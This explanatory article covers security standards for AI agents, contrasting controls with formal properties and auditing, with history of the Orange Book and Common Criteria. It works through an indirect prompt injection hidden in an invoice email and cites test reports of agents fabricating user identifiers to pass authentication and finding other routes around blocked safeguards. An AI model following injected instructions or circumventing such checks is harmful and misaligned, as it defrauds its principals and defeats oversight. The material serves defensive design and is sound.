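# Security standards for AI agents: specifying properties and auditing controls

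## What is a security standard, and what must one for AI agents cover?

A security standard is a published document that states what an organisation, product or computer system must do or be like to count as secure for some purpose. In 2026 the United States government began work on standards for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model connected to software and tools so that it can choose actions and carry them out for someone, such as answering a customer, changing a program or paying a bill.

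A standard for agents can list controls, which are safeguards for an organisation to install, such as multi-factor login. It can also specify properties, which are statements about what the system does or can never do, such as "no agent ever holds more authority than the person it acts for". An auditor can check controls fairly easily, but a system with every control in place may still be insecure. Properties are closer to what the system's owner cares about but harder to check.

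### Who writes standards, and how they come to bind

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in defining a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. According to the *Glossary* on StandardsPortal.org, organisations accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) write American National Standards. ANSI does not write them itself. NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce, publishes its own guidelines but has no general power to make private firms follow them.

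Voluntary standards acquire force in other ways. The simplest is a contract in which the buyer requires conformity, so a seller who falls short is in breach. Governments do the same when they buy, and their purchases can be large enough to change practice across a whole market. An insurer can ask whether an applicant follows the standard before deciding whether to offer cover and at what premium. When someone sues a company for negligence, the court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care, and a well-known published standard is a convenient benchmark.

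Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, expect a NIST standard for agents to gain force through procurement, insurance and negligence suits. "Voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect", they write. This is a forecast rather than a count of court cases, but others share it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to engage early, before the standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions. Wallsten and Oh Lam also worry that a standard that prescribes one architecture favours the firms whose products already use it.

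Regulators sometimes make compliance with a standard mandatory. For example, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires products in the workplace to meet safety requirements, and it recognises private laboratories to assess those products.

### From a requirement to a certificate

Checking something against a standard is called conformity assessment, and Carnahan and Phelps set out its steps. It starts from a requirement that someone can verify objectively. An assessor then gathers evidence. The assessor may test a kettle, measuring some characteristic by a set method, or inspect a building, which relies more on professional judgement. For an organisation, the assessor usually carries out an audit, which ISO and IEC define as a "systematic, independent, documented process" for obtaining records and other information and judging from them how far the organisation fulfils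 the requirements.

Someone then reviews the evidence, decides whether it is enough, and issues a statement that the requirements are met. When the product's maker issues the statement, it is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. Declarations are generally used when little would go wrong if the product fell short, or when penalties and recalls can deal with bad products afterwards. When a body independent of both the maker and the user issues the statement, it is called a certification and is recorded in a certificate.

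A certificate can become out of date, so many schemes add surveillance, in which the certifier repeats some or all of the checks at intervals or retests products taken from the market. Certifiers also need checking, so an accreditation body examines whether a certifier is competent to do this work and, if so, issues a statement confirming it.

A company can obtain a certificate under ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security. The certifier compares the company's written policies and procedures with the standard, within an agreed scope, and continues to audit whether the company follows them. The certificate is evidence about how the company manages security, but much weaker evidence about how any one of its systems will behave on a given day, and a particular system may be outside the scope.

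The choice of requirements matters as much as the checking. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element can't provide confidence that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. Writing a standard for AI agents therefore requires knowing the parts of an agent and which of them can do damage.

### What an AI agent is made of

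NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them. A larger system may contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. NIST adds that companies can run such systems with little or no human oversight.

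Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills. This accounts-payable agent reads suppliers' emails and the attached invoices. It may pay suppliers on an approved list, up to $500 a day in total. It may also start sub-agents, which are other agents that do part of its work. If thirty invoices arrive, for example, it might start three sub-agents and give each of them ten. The company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and whose authority it uses.

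Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four layers in a filing to NIST:

- The model. In the accounts-payable agent this is a language model that takes in an email and the company's instructions and produces the next step, for instance a request to pay invoice 1042.
- The tools. These are the functions that the model can call on: one to read the mailbox, one to look up a supplier, one to send a payment. Together they mark the outer edge of what the agent can do. The company can also narrow a tool from within. An agent that has to make payments, Anthropic observes, does not necessarily have to be able to pay just anyone.
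- The harness. This is the program around the model. It assembles the model's instructions, turns the model's output into properly formed tool calls, carries information from one step to the next, and keeps the loop going until the task is finished. Every action passes through the harness, so it is the natural place to keep a log.
- The execution environment. This is the machine or sealed-off compartment in which everything else runs, with its limits on which files the agent can reach and which network addresses it can contact. These limits hold whatever the model attempts.

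Most security evaluations, according to Anthropic, test whether an attacker can manipulate the model. Anthropic thinks the harness and the execution environment do more to affect how much harm an attack does. A manipulated model can do little harm in a tight compartment with a few narrow tools, but a great deal with access to a broad file system and a store of passwords. A company that sells models has some interest in placing the decisive safeguards in other layers, since its customers usually build those, but the reasoning does not depend on who makes it. A payment tool with a daily limit will refuse any payment above it, whether the model requested the payment by mistake, under an attacker's influence or for a good reason.

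### Why agents pose a different security problem

A payroll program pays hundreds of people a month from the company's account, but a programmer decided in advance which payments it makes and when, so nobody thinks it needs a new kind of standard. The accounts-payable agent has the same access, but a model works out how to use it while the agent is running. Wallsten and Oh Lam surveyed the comments that NIST received and found that filers repeatedly pointed to the combination of authority borrowed from someone else and long chains of actions that no one has scripted.

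The first issue is the agent's authority. When the agent sends a payment, the bank sees a valid instruction from the company. If the agent uses an employee's login, the records may show that the employee paid the bill. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* points out that agents often log in with credentials that belong to someone else or that several users share, so nobody can establish afterwards which of them took an action or who authorised it. Sub-agents add further complications. Anthropic's list of unsolved problems includes what permissions an agent should inherit from the agent that started it, and whether it should pass credentials on to a third agent. In the accounts-payable case, if each of three sub-agents checks only its own spending against the limit, each can pay $200 and pass the check, even though the company has paid out $600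 in total.

Because an agent doesn't follow a script, it can also reach its goal by a route that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that has no access to email but has permission to edit a calendar, and finds it can pass on a message by editing the description of an invitation. Similarly, an accounts-payable agent told to clear all overdue invoices might pay $500 at ten to midnight and another $500 twenty minutes later. Each payment would be within the limit for its day, but the company might still object.

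An outsider can also give the agent instructions. Suppose an email arrives that looks like a paper supplier's monthly invoice. Under the amount due, the sender has added a sentence in white letters on a white background, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and asking for $480 to be sent to a new account today and left out of the daily summary. No employee sees the sentence, but the harness passes the email's text to the model along with the company's own instructions, and the model may act on both. This is an example of prompt injection, in which text in material an agent reads makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. Anthropic calls it "indirect" prompt injection when the text is in a document, a web page or the output of a tool, and says that the agent has no reliable way to distinguish such text from legitimate content. If the accounts-payable agent follows the instructions,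 it sends money to a thief, which is worse than the bad answer a chatbot would give.

The $500 daily limit would not stop that $480 payment, but it would cap the loss at $500 for each day the fraud goes unnoticed. A tool that pays only into bank accounts already on file for approved suppliers would stop the payment. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it had based its list of threats on its own research and on attacks staged by its own testers, not on observed incidents. The filing is therefore better evidence that such attacks can work than of how often criminals try them.

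### NIST's work on agents

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its request for information on 8 January 2026 and took comments until 9 March. Wallsten and Oh Lam counted over 80 substantive comments. The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, not ordinary chatbots. NIST named three sources of risk from putting a machine-learning model inside a system. First, attackers may feed the model hostile data in training or in use (indirect prompt injection is one example). Second, someone may have planted a backdoor in the model. Third, a model that nobody has tampered with may still do harm, for example by following its instructions literally but missing their purpose.

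NIST launched a wider programme on 17 February, while the comment period was still open. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* explains that agents could by then work for hours on their own, manage email and shop for goods, but that adoption might stall without confidence in their reliability. The Initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. NIST also promises "voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standardization" on the programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

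The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST shortens this to CAISSI in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) but kept the existing legal definition, as Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*.

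### One requirement, written two ways

The company in the example wants to be sure that its agent will not drain the account. A standard could address this by requiring a control, such as "access rights are reviewed quarterly", or by stating a property, such as "total payments never exceed $500 a day".

An auditor can check the quarterly reviews in a morning by asking for four dated records and perhaps talking to the manager who signed them. But the company could hold all four reviews on time and still have three sub-agents pay out $200 each on the same day, for a total of $600. The requirement "Total payments never exceed $500 a day" rules this out, whatever safeguards the company uses. It is less obvious what the auditor should examine to check this requirement, because the payment log covers only past days and the requirement also applies to future ones.

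Writers of standards for physical goods have faced a similar choice. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a water pipe. A design standard might require copper of a given gauge and diameter, while a performance standard would set the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test method, leaving the material to the manufacturer. They recommend performance standards where possible, partly to avoid impeding innovation. This advice is easy to follow for pipes, since a laboratory can put a sample under pressure and expect other pipes of the same make to behave much like it. Tests of the accounts-payable agent are harder to generalize from, because its next action depends on its next email, and anyone can write to the mailbox. The remaining question is how an auditor could still establish that its payments will never exceed $500 a day.

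## What is the difference between a control and a property?

If the company in the example puts a payment gateway between its agent and the bank, the gateway is a control, while "the agent's payments never exceed $500 a day" is a property of the resulting system. The property might hold because of the gateway, because the bank applies its own limit, or because someone tops the account up to $500 each morning.

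Whether an auditor can check a property depends on its form. Computer scientists have studied this since the 1970s, and their results show which requirements an auditor can test using logs, which a gateway can enforce, and which need other evidence.

### Four kinds of requirement

A standard could protect the company from its accounts-payable agent with any of four kinds of requirement:

- An outcome: "The company loses no money through the agent."
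- A system property: "The agent and its sub-agents never pay out more than $500 in a day."
- A control: "The company has installed a payment gateway."
- A management process: "A manager reviews the agent's risks every quarter."

Any one of these can be true without the others. The fraudulent $480 invoice costs the company money but stays within the daily limit. A company with a gateway can still overspend if the agent also has the password to the bank's website, or if the gateway counts each sub-agent's payments separately. A manager can review the risks every quarter and do nothing about them. A company with no safeguards at all may lose nothing for years because nobody has attacked it, so a good outcome is weak evidence that the system is secure.

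To show that the property follows from the control, someone has to argue that every payment goes through the gateway and that the gateway totals the payments correctly. The first claim is itself a property, even though it mentions a control. A single sentence of a standard may contain both a property and a control.

Regulators of food plants and chemical works have had to choose between similar kinds of rule. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. Technology-based rules, which other writers call means-based, specify the equipment a firm must use or the steps it must follow. Performance-based rules set the results it must achieve or avoid. Management-based rules require it to plan. For example, in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each meat and poultry plant to work out where contamination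 could enter its process, set limits at those points and keep records of its monitoring. Inspectors had previously checked meat by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal microbes.

In these terms, the payment gateway is a technology-based requirement and the quarterly review is a management-based one. The outcome and the system property would both count as performance-based, although one is much easier to check than the other. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* separates them because it classifies rules by whether they address the whole problem or one component of it, as well as by whether they command means or ends. Coglianese's slides on this scheme give "Keep workplace free from recognized hazards" as an end set for the whole problem, and reserve "performance-based" for results required at some point on the path to the problem. The $500 limit is performance-based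 in this narrower sense, because overspending is one path to losing money.

The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) notes that people sometimes call management rules "performance-based", so a buyer should check whether a standard with that label requires a result or only a plan.

Coglianese and Lazer also describe when each type works. Technology-based rules suit an industry whose firms operate in similar ways and change slowly. Performance-based rules suit cases where the regulator can measure the result at reasonable cost. Management-based rules are for cases where neither is true. Companies give their agents different tools and often replace the underlying models, so one fixed list of controls is unlikely to fit them all for long. It therefore matters whether an auditor can measure properties, because the remaining option is management rules,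 which can be weak on their own. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required firms to write plans for using less of them but not to carry the plans out. Even so, about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of their projects. According to the National Academies, regulators tend to combine management rules with rules aimed at particular sources of risk.

### Which requirements a log can refute

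*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the definitions that computer scientists use. It represents one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. For the accounts-payable agent, a state would include the time and the payments made so far. The $500 property is then the set of all runs in which no day's total exceeds $500. The agent has this property only if every run it could produce is in that set, including runs that nobody has seen.

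A safety property states that some "bad thing" never happens. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i steps, and β for any way of continuing. A property P is a safety property if, for every run σ:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

Whenever a run breaks the property, it has done so by some definite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the breach. Suppose the agent has paid out $450 on Tuesday and then pays another $100 that day. Tuesday's total is now $550, and the agent can't lower it later. A refund would reduce the company's loss but not the amount the agent paid out. An auditor with a complete log of Tuesday's payments can find the breach by adding them up.

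A liveness property states that some "good thing" eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property. One example is "if the company revokes the agent's authority, the revocation eventually takes effect". If the agent is still making payments a week after the company revokes its authority, the log does not show a violation, because the revocation might still take effect later. No finite log could show one, so nobody could ever catch a vendor breaking this promise.

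A log can show that a requirement with a deadline was violated. If "revocation takes effect within 60 seconds" is the requirement and a permission is revoked at noon, a payment made with that permission at 12:05 is a violation, whatever happens later. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) makes the same point about access to a shared resource: a log can show that someone waited longer than a set maximum, but not that someone will wait forever. The author of a standard can therefore often make a liveness requirement, which says that something must eventually happen, checkable by adding a deadline, although someone then has to choose and defend the number.

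Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the agent pays each invoice eventually, but never before a manager approves it" contains one of each. A log can show that the agent paid an invoice too early, but not that it will never pay an outstanding one.

A log can refute a safety property but can't prove it, because the property also covers future runs. According to Alpern and Schneider, a proof rests on an invariance argument. This shows that a statement is true at the start and that every possible step keeps it true. For the spending limit, let s be the total paid so far today, which returns to zero at midnight. Suppose the gateway allows a payment of a dollars only if

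s + a ≤ 500

and then adds a to s. The total is within the limit at midnight, and each payment the gateway allows leaves it within the limit, so it never exceeds $500. If three sub-agents each request $200, the gateway allows the first two payments and refuses the third.

This argument holds whatever the model does and whatever emails it reads, provided that every payment goes through the gateway and the gateway handles one request at a time. If the gateway handled requests concurrently, three that arrived while s was still zero could all pass. An auditor can check both conditions without predicting the agent's next action.

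### What a gateway can enforce

The gateway prevents overspending that a log would only reveal afterward. It is an example of what Schneider calls execution monitoring, in which a mechanism watches the steps of a running system and stops the system when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way.

Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It observes a single run, so it has to evaluate that run without comparing it with others. It also has no access to later steps, so it has to stop a run that is unacceptable so far, even if a later step might have made it acceptable, because the run could end before that step. Finally, it has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

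A monitor can be simple. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it doesn't allow sending in the "file read" state. The payment gateway needs to remember only the day's total.

However, monitors can't enforce some safety properties. If a rule limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource, a log will show when someone has waited too long, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. Whether a gateway can enforce the 60-second revocation rule therefore depends on how the rule is worded. The gateway can enforce "no payment leaves the account more than 60 seconds after revocation" by blocking late payments, provided it receives notice of the revocation in time. If the rule is "every sub-agent confirms within 60 seconds that it has stopped", the gateway can only report a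 failure, because a sub-agent that has crashed will not reply.

Researchers have begun to apply this theory to AI agents. *VIGIL* (2026) presents a monitor for agent "skills" and expresses its rules as safety properties of the whole sequence of tool calls. One such rule allows an action only after a particular check, so a monitor that considers each request in isolation can't enforce it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) discusses monitors that can also suppress an action and put it back later, so they can enforce more than monitors that only halt a run. A payment gateway of this type could hold a large payment and release it once a manager approves it.

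Any such guarantee depends on how its terms are defined. Schneider warns that a program might have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and that a rule against sending has to cover them all. Similarly, a limit on "payments" has to cover every way the agent can spend money, such as buying gift cards or accepting a supplier's offer of credit. This matters more for AI agents because they can find routes that nobody listed. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which models made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and found other unsafe routes after a safeguard blocked the direct one.

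The survey also concludes that current runtime monitors for agents can guarantee compliance only one step or a short stretch ahead. Rules about a running total avoid this problem because the same sum works every day of the year, but rules about long chains of varied actions are harder to guarantee.

### Requirements that compare runs

Suppose the standard requires that emails never influence who gets paid. The log records that an email arrived from the paper supplier and that the agent then sent $480 to a bank account. To tell whether the email influenced the choice of account, the auditor also needs to know where the money would have gone if the email had been different.

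Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a name to requirements like this one. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of runs that a system can produce, as opposed to a requirement that each run must meet on its own. Their leading example is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982 to protect secrets. It requires that removing the commands of users with high security clearance makes no difference to what users with low clearance observe. For the accounts-payable agent, the untrusted emails take the place of the secret commands, and the payments take the place of the observations. In its simplest form the requirement is:

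for all runs t and t′, if trusted(t) = trusted(t′), then payees(t) = payees(t′)

Here "trusted" covers every input except the emails, including the company's instructions and its list of suppliers. An auditor could look for a violation by running the agent twice with the same trusted inputs, adding a hidden sentence to one email in the second run. If the money goes to a different account, that pair of runs violates the requirement.

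Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if k runs are always enough to expose a violation. They prove that checking a k-safety requirement on one system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies of it running side by side. The formula above is a 2-safety requirement, so an invariance argument about two copies of the agent could prove it.

Developers usually configure language models to generate output partly at random, so two runs may differ even when the emails are identical. A different payee in the second run therefore doesn't prove that the hidden sentence caused the change. Generalized noninterference is a version of noninterference for systems whose behaviour varies in this way. It requires that for any two runs there is a possible third run with the untrusted input of one and the trusted events of the other. Roughly, any payment the agent could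 make after reading one email, it could also make after reading another.

No finite set of test runs can refute this version, because the missing third run might still occur. It is also too weak for the company's purposes. An agent could satisfy it while sending money to a thief once in a million runs when the email is harmless and every time when the email contains the hidden sentence, because the same payments are possible in both cases. A tester would instead have to run the agent many times on each email and compare how often the money goes to the thief, which gives statistical evidence but no proof.

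Claims about rates are also difficult to test. Clarkson and Schneider show that no finite set of observations can strictly refute a limit on a system's average response time over all its runs, since enough fast runs could still bring the average down. The same is true of "Fewer than 1% of prompt injections succeed", which also limits an average. A tester can estimate the rate, but only by assuming that the attacks in the test resemble the ones the agent will face.

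The company can avoid much of this by relying on the system's design. If ordinary software takes the account number from a supplier file that only employees can edit, the email's text can't change the account number, however the model responds to it. But the company first has to narrow the requirement. Taken literally, "emails never influence who gets paid" would stop the agent from doing its job, because an invoice that arrives by email is a good reason to pay the supplier who sent it. The company presumably wants emails to affect which approved supplier gets paid and when, but never which account that supplier's money goes to.

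Monitors can't enforce noninterference directly. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies Schneider's limit to AI agents and concludes that their guardrails, which watch one run at a time, can't enforce requirements that relate several runs. But Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a stricter safety property that implies the desired one. Here, that property could be "Each supplier's money goes only to the account an employee entered for that supplier," which a gateway can check for every payment. The stricter rule also blocks some harmless payments, such as one to a supplier who really has changed banks, until an employee updates the file. A thief would then have to fool the employee into entering the wrong account.

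### Writing down what the user meant

"The agent does what the user meant" has a more basic problem. It doesn't say which runs are acceptable, so an auditor can't check a run against it. The agent that pays $500 on each side of midnight has kept to the daily limit as written, whatever the company meant. If the company changes the rule to "no more than $500 in any 24 hours", the two payments clearly violate it, and an auditor can see this in a log.

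Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that people who build AI agents lack a shared way to write properties down. They give the example of an imagined financial firm whose AI assistant drafts emails to clients. An attacker hides an instruction in a news story, telling the assistant to recommend that the client wire money to a certain account. The assistant includes the recommendation, and a busy manager sends the email. The firm had logs and had restricted the assistant to drafting, but it had no software-checkable rule that news stories may inform a summary and may not produce recommendations to act.

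Kumar and Jha divide the oversight of agents into five layers: seeing what the agent does, specifying what it should do, controlling its access to tools, evaluating it, and stepping in when something goes wrong. They consider specification the least developed. Different teams call much the same thing a policy, an invariant or a constitution, and they can't combine the rules they write. The rules are often in the model's written instructions, which individual engineers change without formal review. Kumar and Jha acknowledge that good tools exist for parts of the job, such as Cedar and Open Policy Agent, which let organisations write access rules that software can apply. But they think Cedar is not well suited to rules about a model's behaviour.

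Kumar and Jha propose that specifications about the same concept should mean the same thing in every system, and their own examples show why a common vocabulary would help. Their specification for a travel-booking agent keeps total charges "in session" within the user's budget, while the company's $500 limit applies per day. A vendor could reasonably describe either rule as a spending limit, but an agent that opened two sessions on the same day could spend the budget twice and still satisfy the travel rule.

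Kumar and Jha give limited evidence for the gap. They looked through a range of agent frameworks, policy languages and published documents but left a structured survey for a later paper, and they report no measurements from their prototype. However, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem, finding that developers write multi-step safety policies from scratch for each application, in ordinary program code that is hard to audit or reuse. It tests a formal language for stating such policies, and *VIGIL* offers another. Suitable languages therefore exist, so the problem seems to be mainly a lack of agreement on which to use. Kumar and Jha themselves call it a "coordination gap".

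A shared language would not solve every problem. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* warns that its more discriminating policies rely on parts of the record that an attacker can write to. If the gateway decides whether a payment is routine by reading the invoice description, a thief can describe a fraudulent payment as routine.

### Are properties too vague to check?

People often object that properties written into a standard are vague or that nobody can verify them. These are separate faults, and the requirements discussed above differ in which they have. Coglianese and Lazer give the objection some support, observing that performance-based rules depend on measuring results, which is often difficult or very expensive.

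| Requirement | Is it vague? | Can an auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total payments never exceed $500 a day | No, once "day" and "payment" have definitions | Yes: a complete log can refute it, and an argument about the gateway can prove it |
| Revocation eventually takes effect | No | No finite log can refute it; with a 60-second deadline, a log can |
| Emails never influence who gets paid | Partly, until someone says which influences are legitimate | Not from one log; it takes paired runs or an argument from the design |
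| The agent does what the user meant | Yes | Not until someone writes down what the user meant |

The objection therefore applies to "what the user meant" but not to the spending limit. Adding a deadline fixes the revocation requirement. The email requirement is the hardest to judge. An auditor can check it, but this takes more skill than reading a log, and if the model itself chooses the account number, the result will be an estimate.

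Controls can be vague too. An auditor could confirm in minutes that "the company has installed a payment gateway", but the statement leaves open whether the gateway has to cover sub-agents and whether the agent may have some other way to pay. Making the control more precise means stating two properties: every payment by the agent or its sub-agents passes through the gateway, and the gateway refuses any payment that would take the day's total above $500.

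## How did security standards come to be lists of controls?

The US Department of Defense published one of the earliest standards for secure computers, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, in 1983 and revised it in 1985. The Orange Book, as it was known, specified a property and, for its highest rating, required manufacturers to prove mathematically that their designs kept classified information from people without clearance. Few buyers wanted products with that rating, and most of the security standards that companies follow today consist mainly of controls.

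### The Orange Book

In the late 1960s computers began to serve many users at once, and military offices wanted to keep classified files on machines that people without clearance also used. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which mostly carried unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally had to classify a mission. In 1970 a panel of experts reported that existing technology could not protect secrets on machines shared in this way.

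A 1972 study for the Air Force proposed a component called a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to read or change data against rules on who may do so. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyze and test completely. The payment gateway would need the same qualities to enforce the accounts-payable agent's $500 limit.

The government first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s the Department of Defense decided instead to publish criteria and evaluate commercial products against them, which manufacturers disliked less than building to a government specification. The criteria would also give buyers a yardstick and requirements to put in contracts. As the Department of Defense (1985) defined them, there were seven classes:

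| Class | What it adds |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the product failed to meet any higher class |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another |
| C2 | Individual logins, a log of who did what, and no leftover data in reused storage |
| B1 | Labels such as "Secret" on data, with access rules that users can't override |
| B2 | A formal statement of the security policy, and a search for covert channels (hidden ways for one program to signal to another) |
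| B3 | A reference monitor that meets all three requirements |
| A1 | No new features, but a formal specification of the design and a proof about it |

The rules that begin at class B1 compare security levels and also check categories. A program may read a file only if L(program) ≥ L(file), and may write to it only if L(program) ≤ L(file), where L is the security level. The write rule stops a program working at the Secret level from copying what it has read into an unclassified file. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a mathematical model of these rules and proved that a system that starts in a secure state stays secure through any sequence of permitted steps. Their proof is an invariance argument, like the one about the gateway's running total.

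For class A1, the manufacturer had to write a formal model of the security policy and prove that it was consistent and sufficient. It then had to write a formal specification of the design and show that it matched the model, using formal methods where tools existed. Finally, it had to show informally that the code matched the specification. The proof covered the design but not the code, so a mistake in the code could still let secrets out. The Department of Defense left proofs about source code to a possible future class because it considered most improvements on A1 beyond the technology of the time.

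The A1 requirements also forbid a program that acts for a user from having a higher clearance than that user. This is an early form of a property that matters for AI agents.

Teams of government evaluators checked the products. For an A1 product, at least two members of the team needed master's degrees, and at least one had to be able to do work as difficult as adding a device driver to the system. The team had to devise at least 25 of its own tests for getting around the protections, and each member had to spend at least 50 hours on hands-on testing. A product at C1 or C2 needed only five such tests and 20 hours. Products that passed went on a public list with their ratings. A rating described only the product, so an agency still had to examine its own installation before putting classified information on it.

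### Why the government settled for C2

By 1990 evaluators had rated only two general-purpose operating systems at B2 or above, Multics and SCOMP, both of which grew out of government-supported research. Lipner attributes this mainly to weak demand. Digital Equipment, a large computer manufacturer, cancelled its own high-security evaluation that year because it thought the market was too small. Lipner had worked for Digital Equipment, so his account is partly a manufacturer's view, but the short list of products supports it.

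The property was also a poor fit for much ordinary work. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model for military email, it was almost unusable. Designers could exempt certain "trusted" programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened what the proof established. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Computer Security and the U.S. Military*, identify two complications for formal proofs of security, these exemptions and the covert channels that nobody could eliminate in practice.

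Even the lower classes led to disputes about what their terms meant. Class C2 required control over access to "named objects", and manufacturers and evaluators disagreed about whether this covered the channels that programs use to communicate. In 1988 one contributor to their shared online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". IBM expected a C2 rating for its access-control product RACF but received C1, apparently because RACF did not ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones.

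In 1987 the government adopted a policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. More manufacturers then sought evaluations. The Orange Book describes systems at this level as "characterized by the set of computer security mechanisms that they possess", whereas systems in the higher classes get their security more from their design. The government was therefore mostly asking for a set of features when it settled for C2.

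Those features, such as individual logins and audit logs, are now common. Lipner thinks the Orange Book may deserve some credit for this, although manufacturers might have added them anyway.

### The Common Criteria

Other countries had set up their own evaluation schemes, partly because the American one was open only to US manufacturers. As a result, a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to pass two evaluations. In the late 1990s the governments involved agreed to replace their schemes with the Common Criteria.

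The new standard also addressed a problem with the Orange Book's classes, which combined features and evidence in fixed packages. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a retrospective blog post, calls these packages well thought out but says they worked poorly outside their original use. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* notes that they applied explicitly to standalone computers, which was awkward once most computers were on networks.

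Under the Common Criteria, a manufacturer writes a document called a security target for its product. For the payment gateway, the security target might start with a threat, such as sub-agents making payments that together exceed the company's limit. It would then state the security objective that the gateway must refuse any payment that would take the day's total above $500. To meet the objective, the manufacturer selects functional requirements from a catalogue, for example that the gateway identifies whoever requests a payment and records the request.

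The manufacturer separately chooses an assurance level from 1 to 7, which determines how closely the evaluators examine the product. Level 1 relies mostly on testing the product's functions, while level 7 requires formal verification of the design. A government or a group of buyers can also write a protection profile, which sets requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls.

The Common Criteria can therefore express a property and demand strong evidence for it, but the manufacturer has considerable influence over what the evaluators check. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report on the US scheme by the Government Accountability Office, explains that a certified product has met its own security claims but is not necessarily secure. If evaluators found a flaw in a feature, the manufacturer could remove that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. The DoD Office of Inspector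 General's *Management Advisory* (2025) explains that the current scheme also gives manufacturers such freedom, so the maker of a network device that also provides secure remote access can have only one of these uses tested.

Commercial laboratories carry out the evaluations, and the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the body that reviews their results and issues certificates. The manufacturer chooses the laboratory and negotiates the price. By 2006, 22 countries recognised one another's results at levels 1 to 4, so certificates gave manufacturers access to several markets. Since July 2002, US policy has required agencies to buy evaluated security products for national security systems.

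GAO found that 15 of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products reported benefits, and officials said that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But the scheme had not collected data showing whether products became more secure. Its officials blamed confidentiality agreements between laboratories and manufacturers.

Certification was slow. Manufacturers took about six months on average to prepare the paperwork before testing could begin, and ten agencies complained that the certified versions were not the latest ones. In Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006), an executive at the network equipment maker Cisco said that products can be obsolete by the time they are approved. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) reported that Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, considered the scheme sound but "not cost-effective".

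These delays matter because a certificate applies to one version of a product. When the manufacturer releases an upgrade, it has to pay for another evaluation or at least have someone check the changes. Attackers may also find flaws in the version that the laboratory examined. In October 2023 a laboratory searched public records for known flaws in two Ivanti products that control access to networks. Ivanti disclosed several serious flaws in early 2024, and the laboratory did some retesting on 6 February with patches installed. Two days later Ivanti disclosed another flaw. The reviewers, who said they were unaware of it, certified both products on 23 February. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the products were still on the approved list in July 2025.

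By the mid-2000s some participating governments had begun to doubt that the detailed evaluations were worthwhile, since independent researchers were finding security problems in evaluated products as easily as in unevaluated ones. The governments eventually moved towards narrow lists of features with set tests for each. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

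### ISO 27001 and the management of security

In the early 1990s, a group of British companies worked with the government's trade department on a different approach. *Information Security* (2002), from the British standards body BSI, lists Shell, Unilever, BT and Marks and Spencer among the group's members. These companies needed to protect information across offices, staff and many kinds of computer, so a rating for one product would not have been enough. In February 1995 they published BS 7799, a code of practice that recommended controls.

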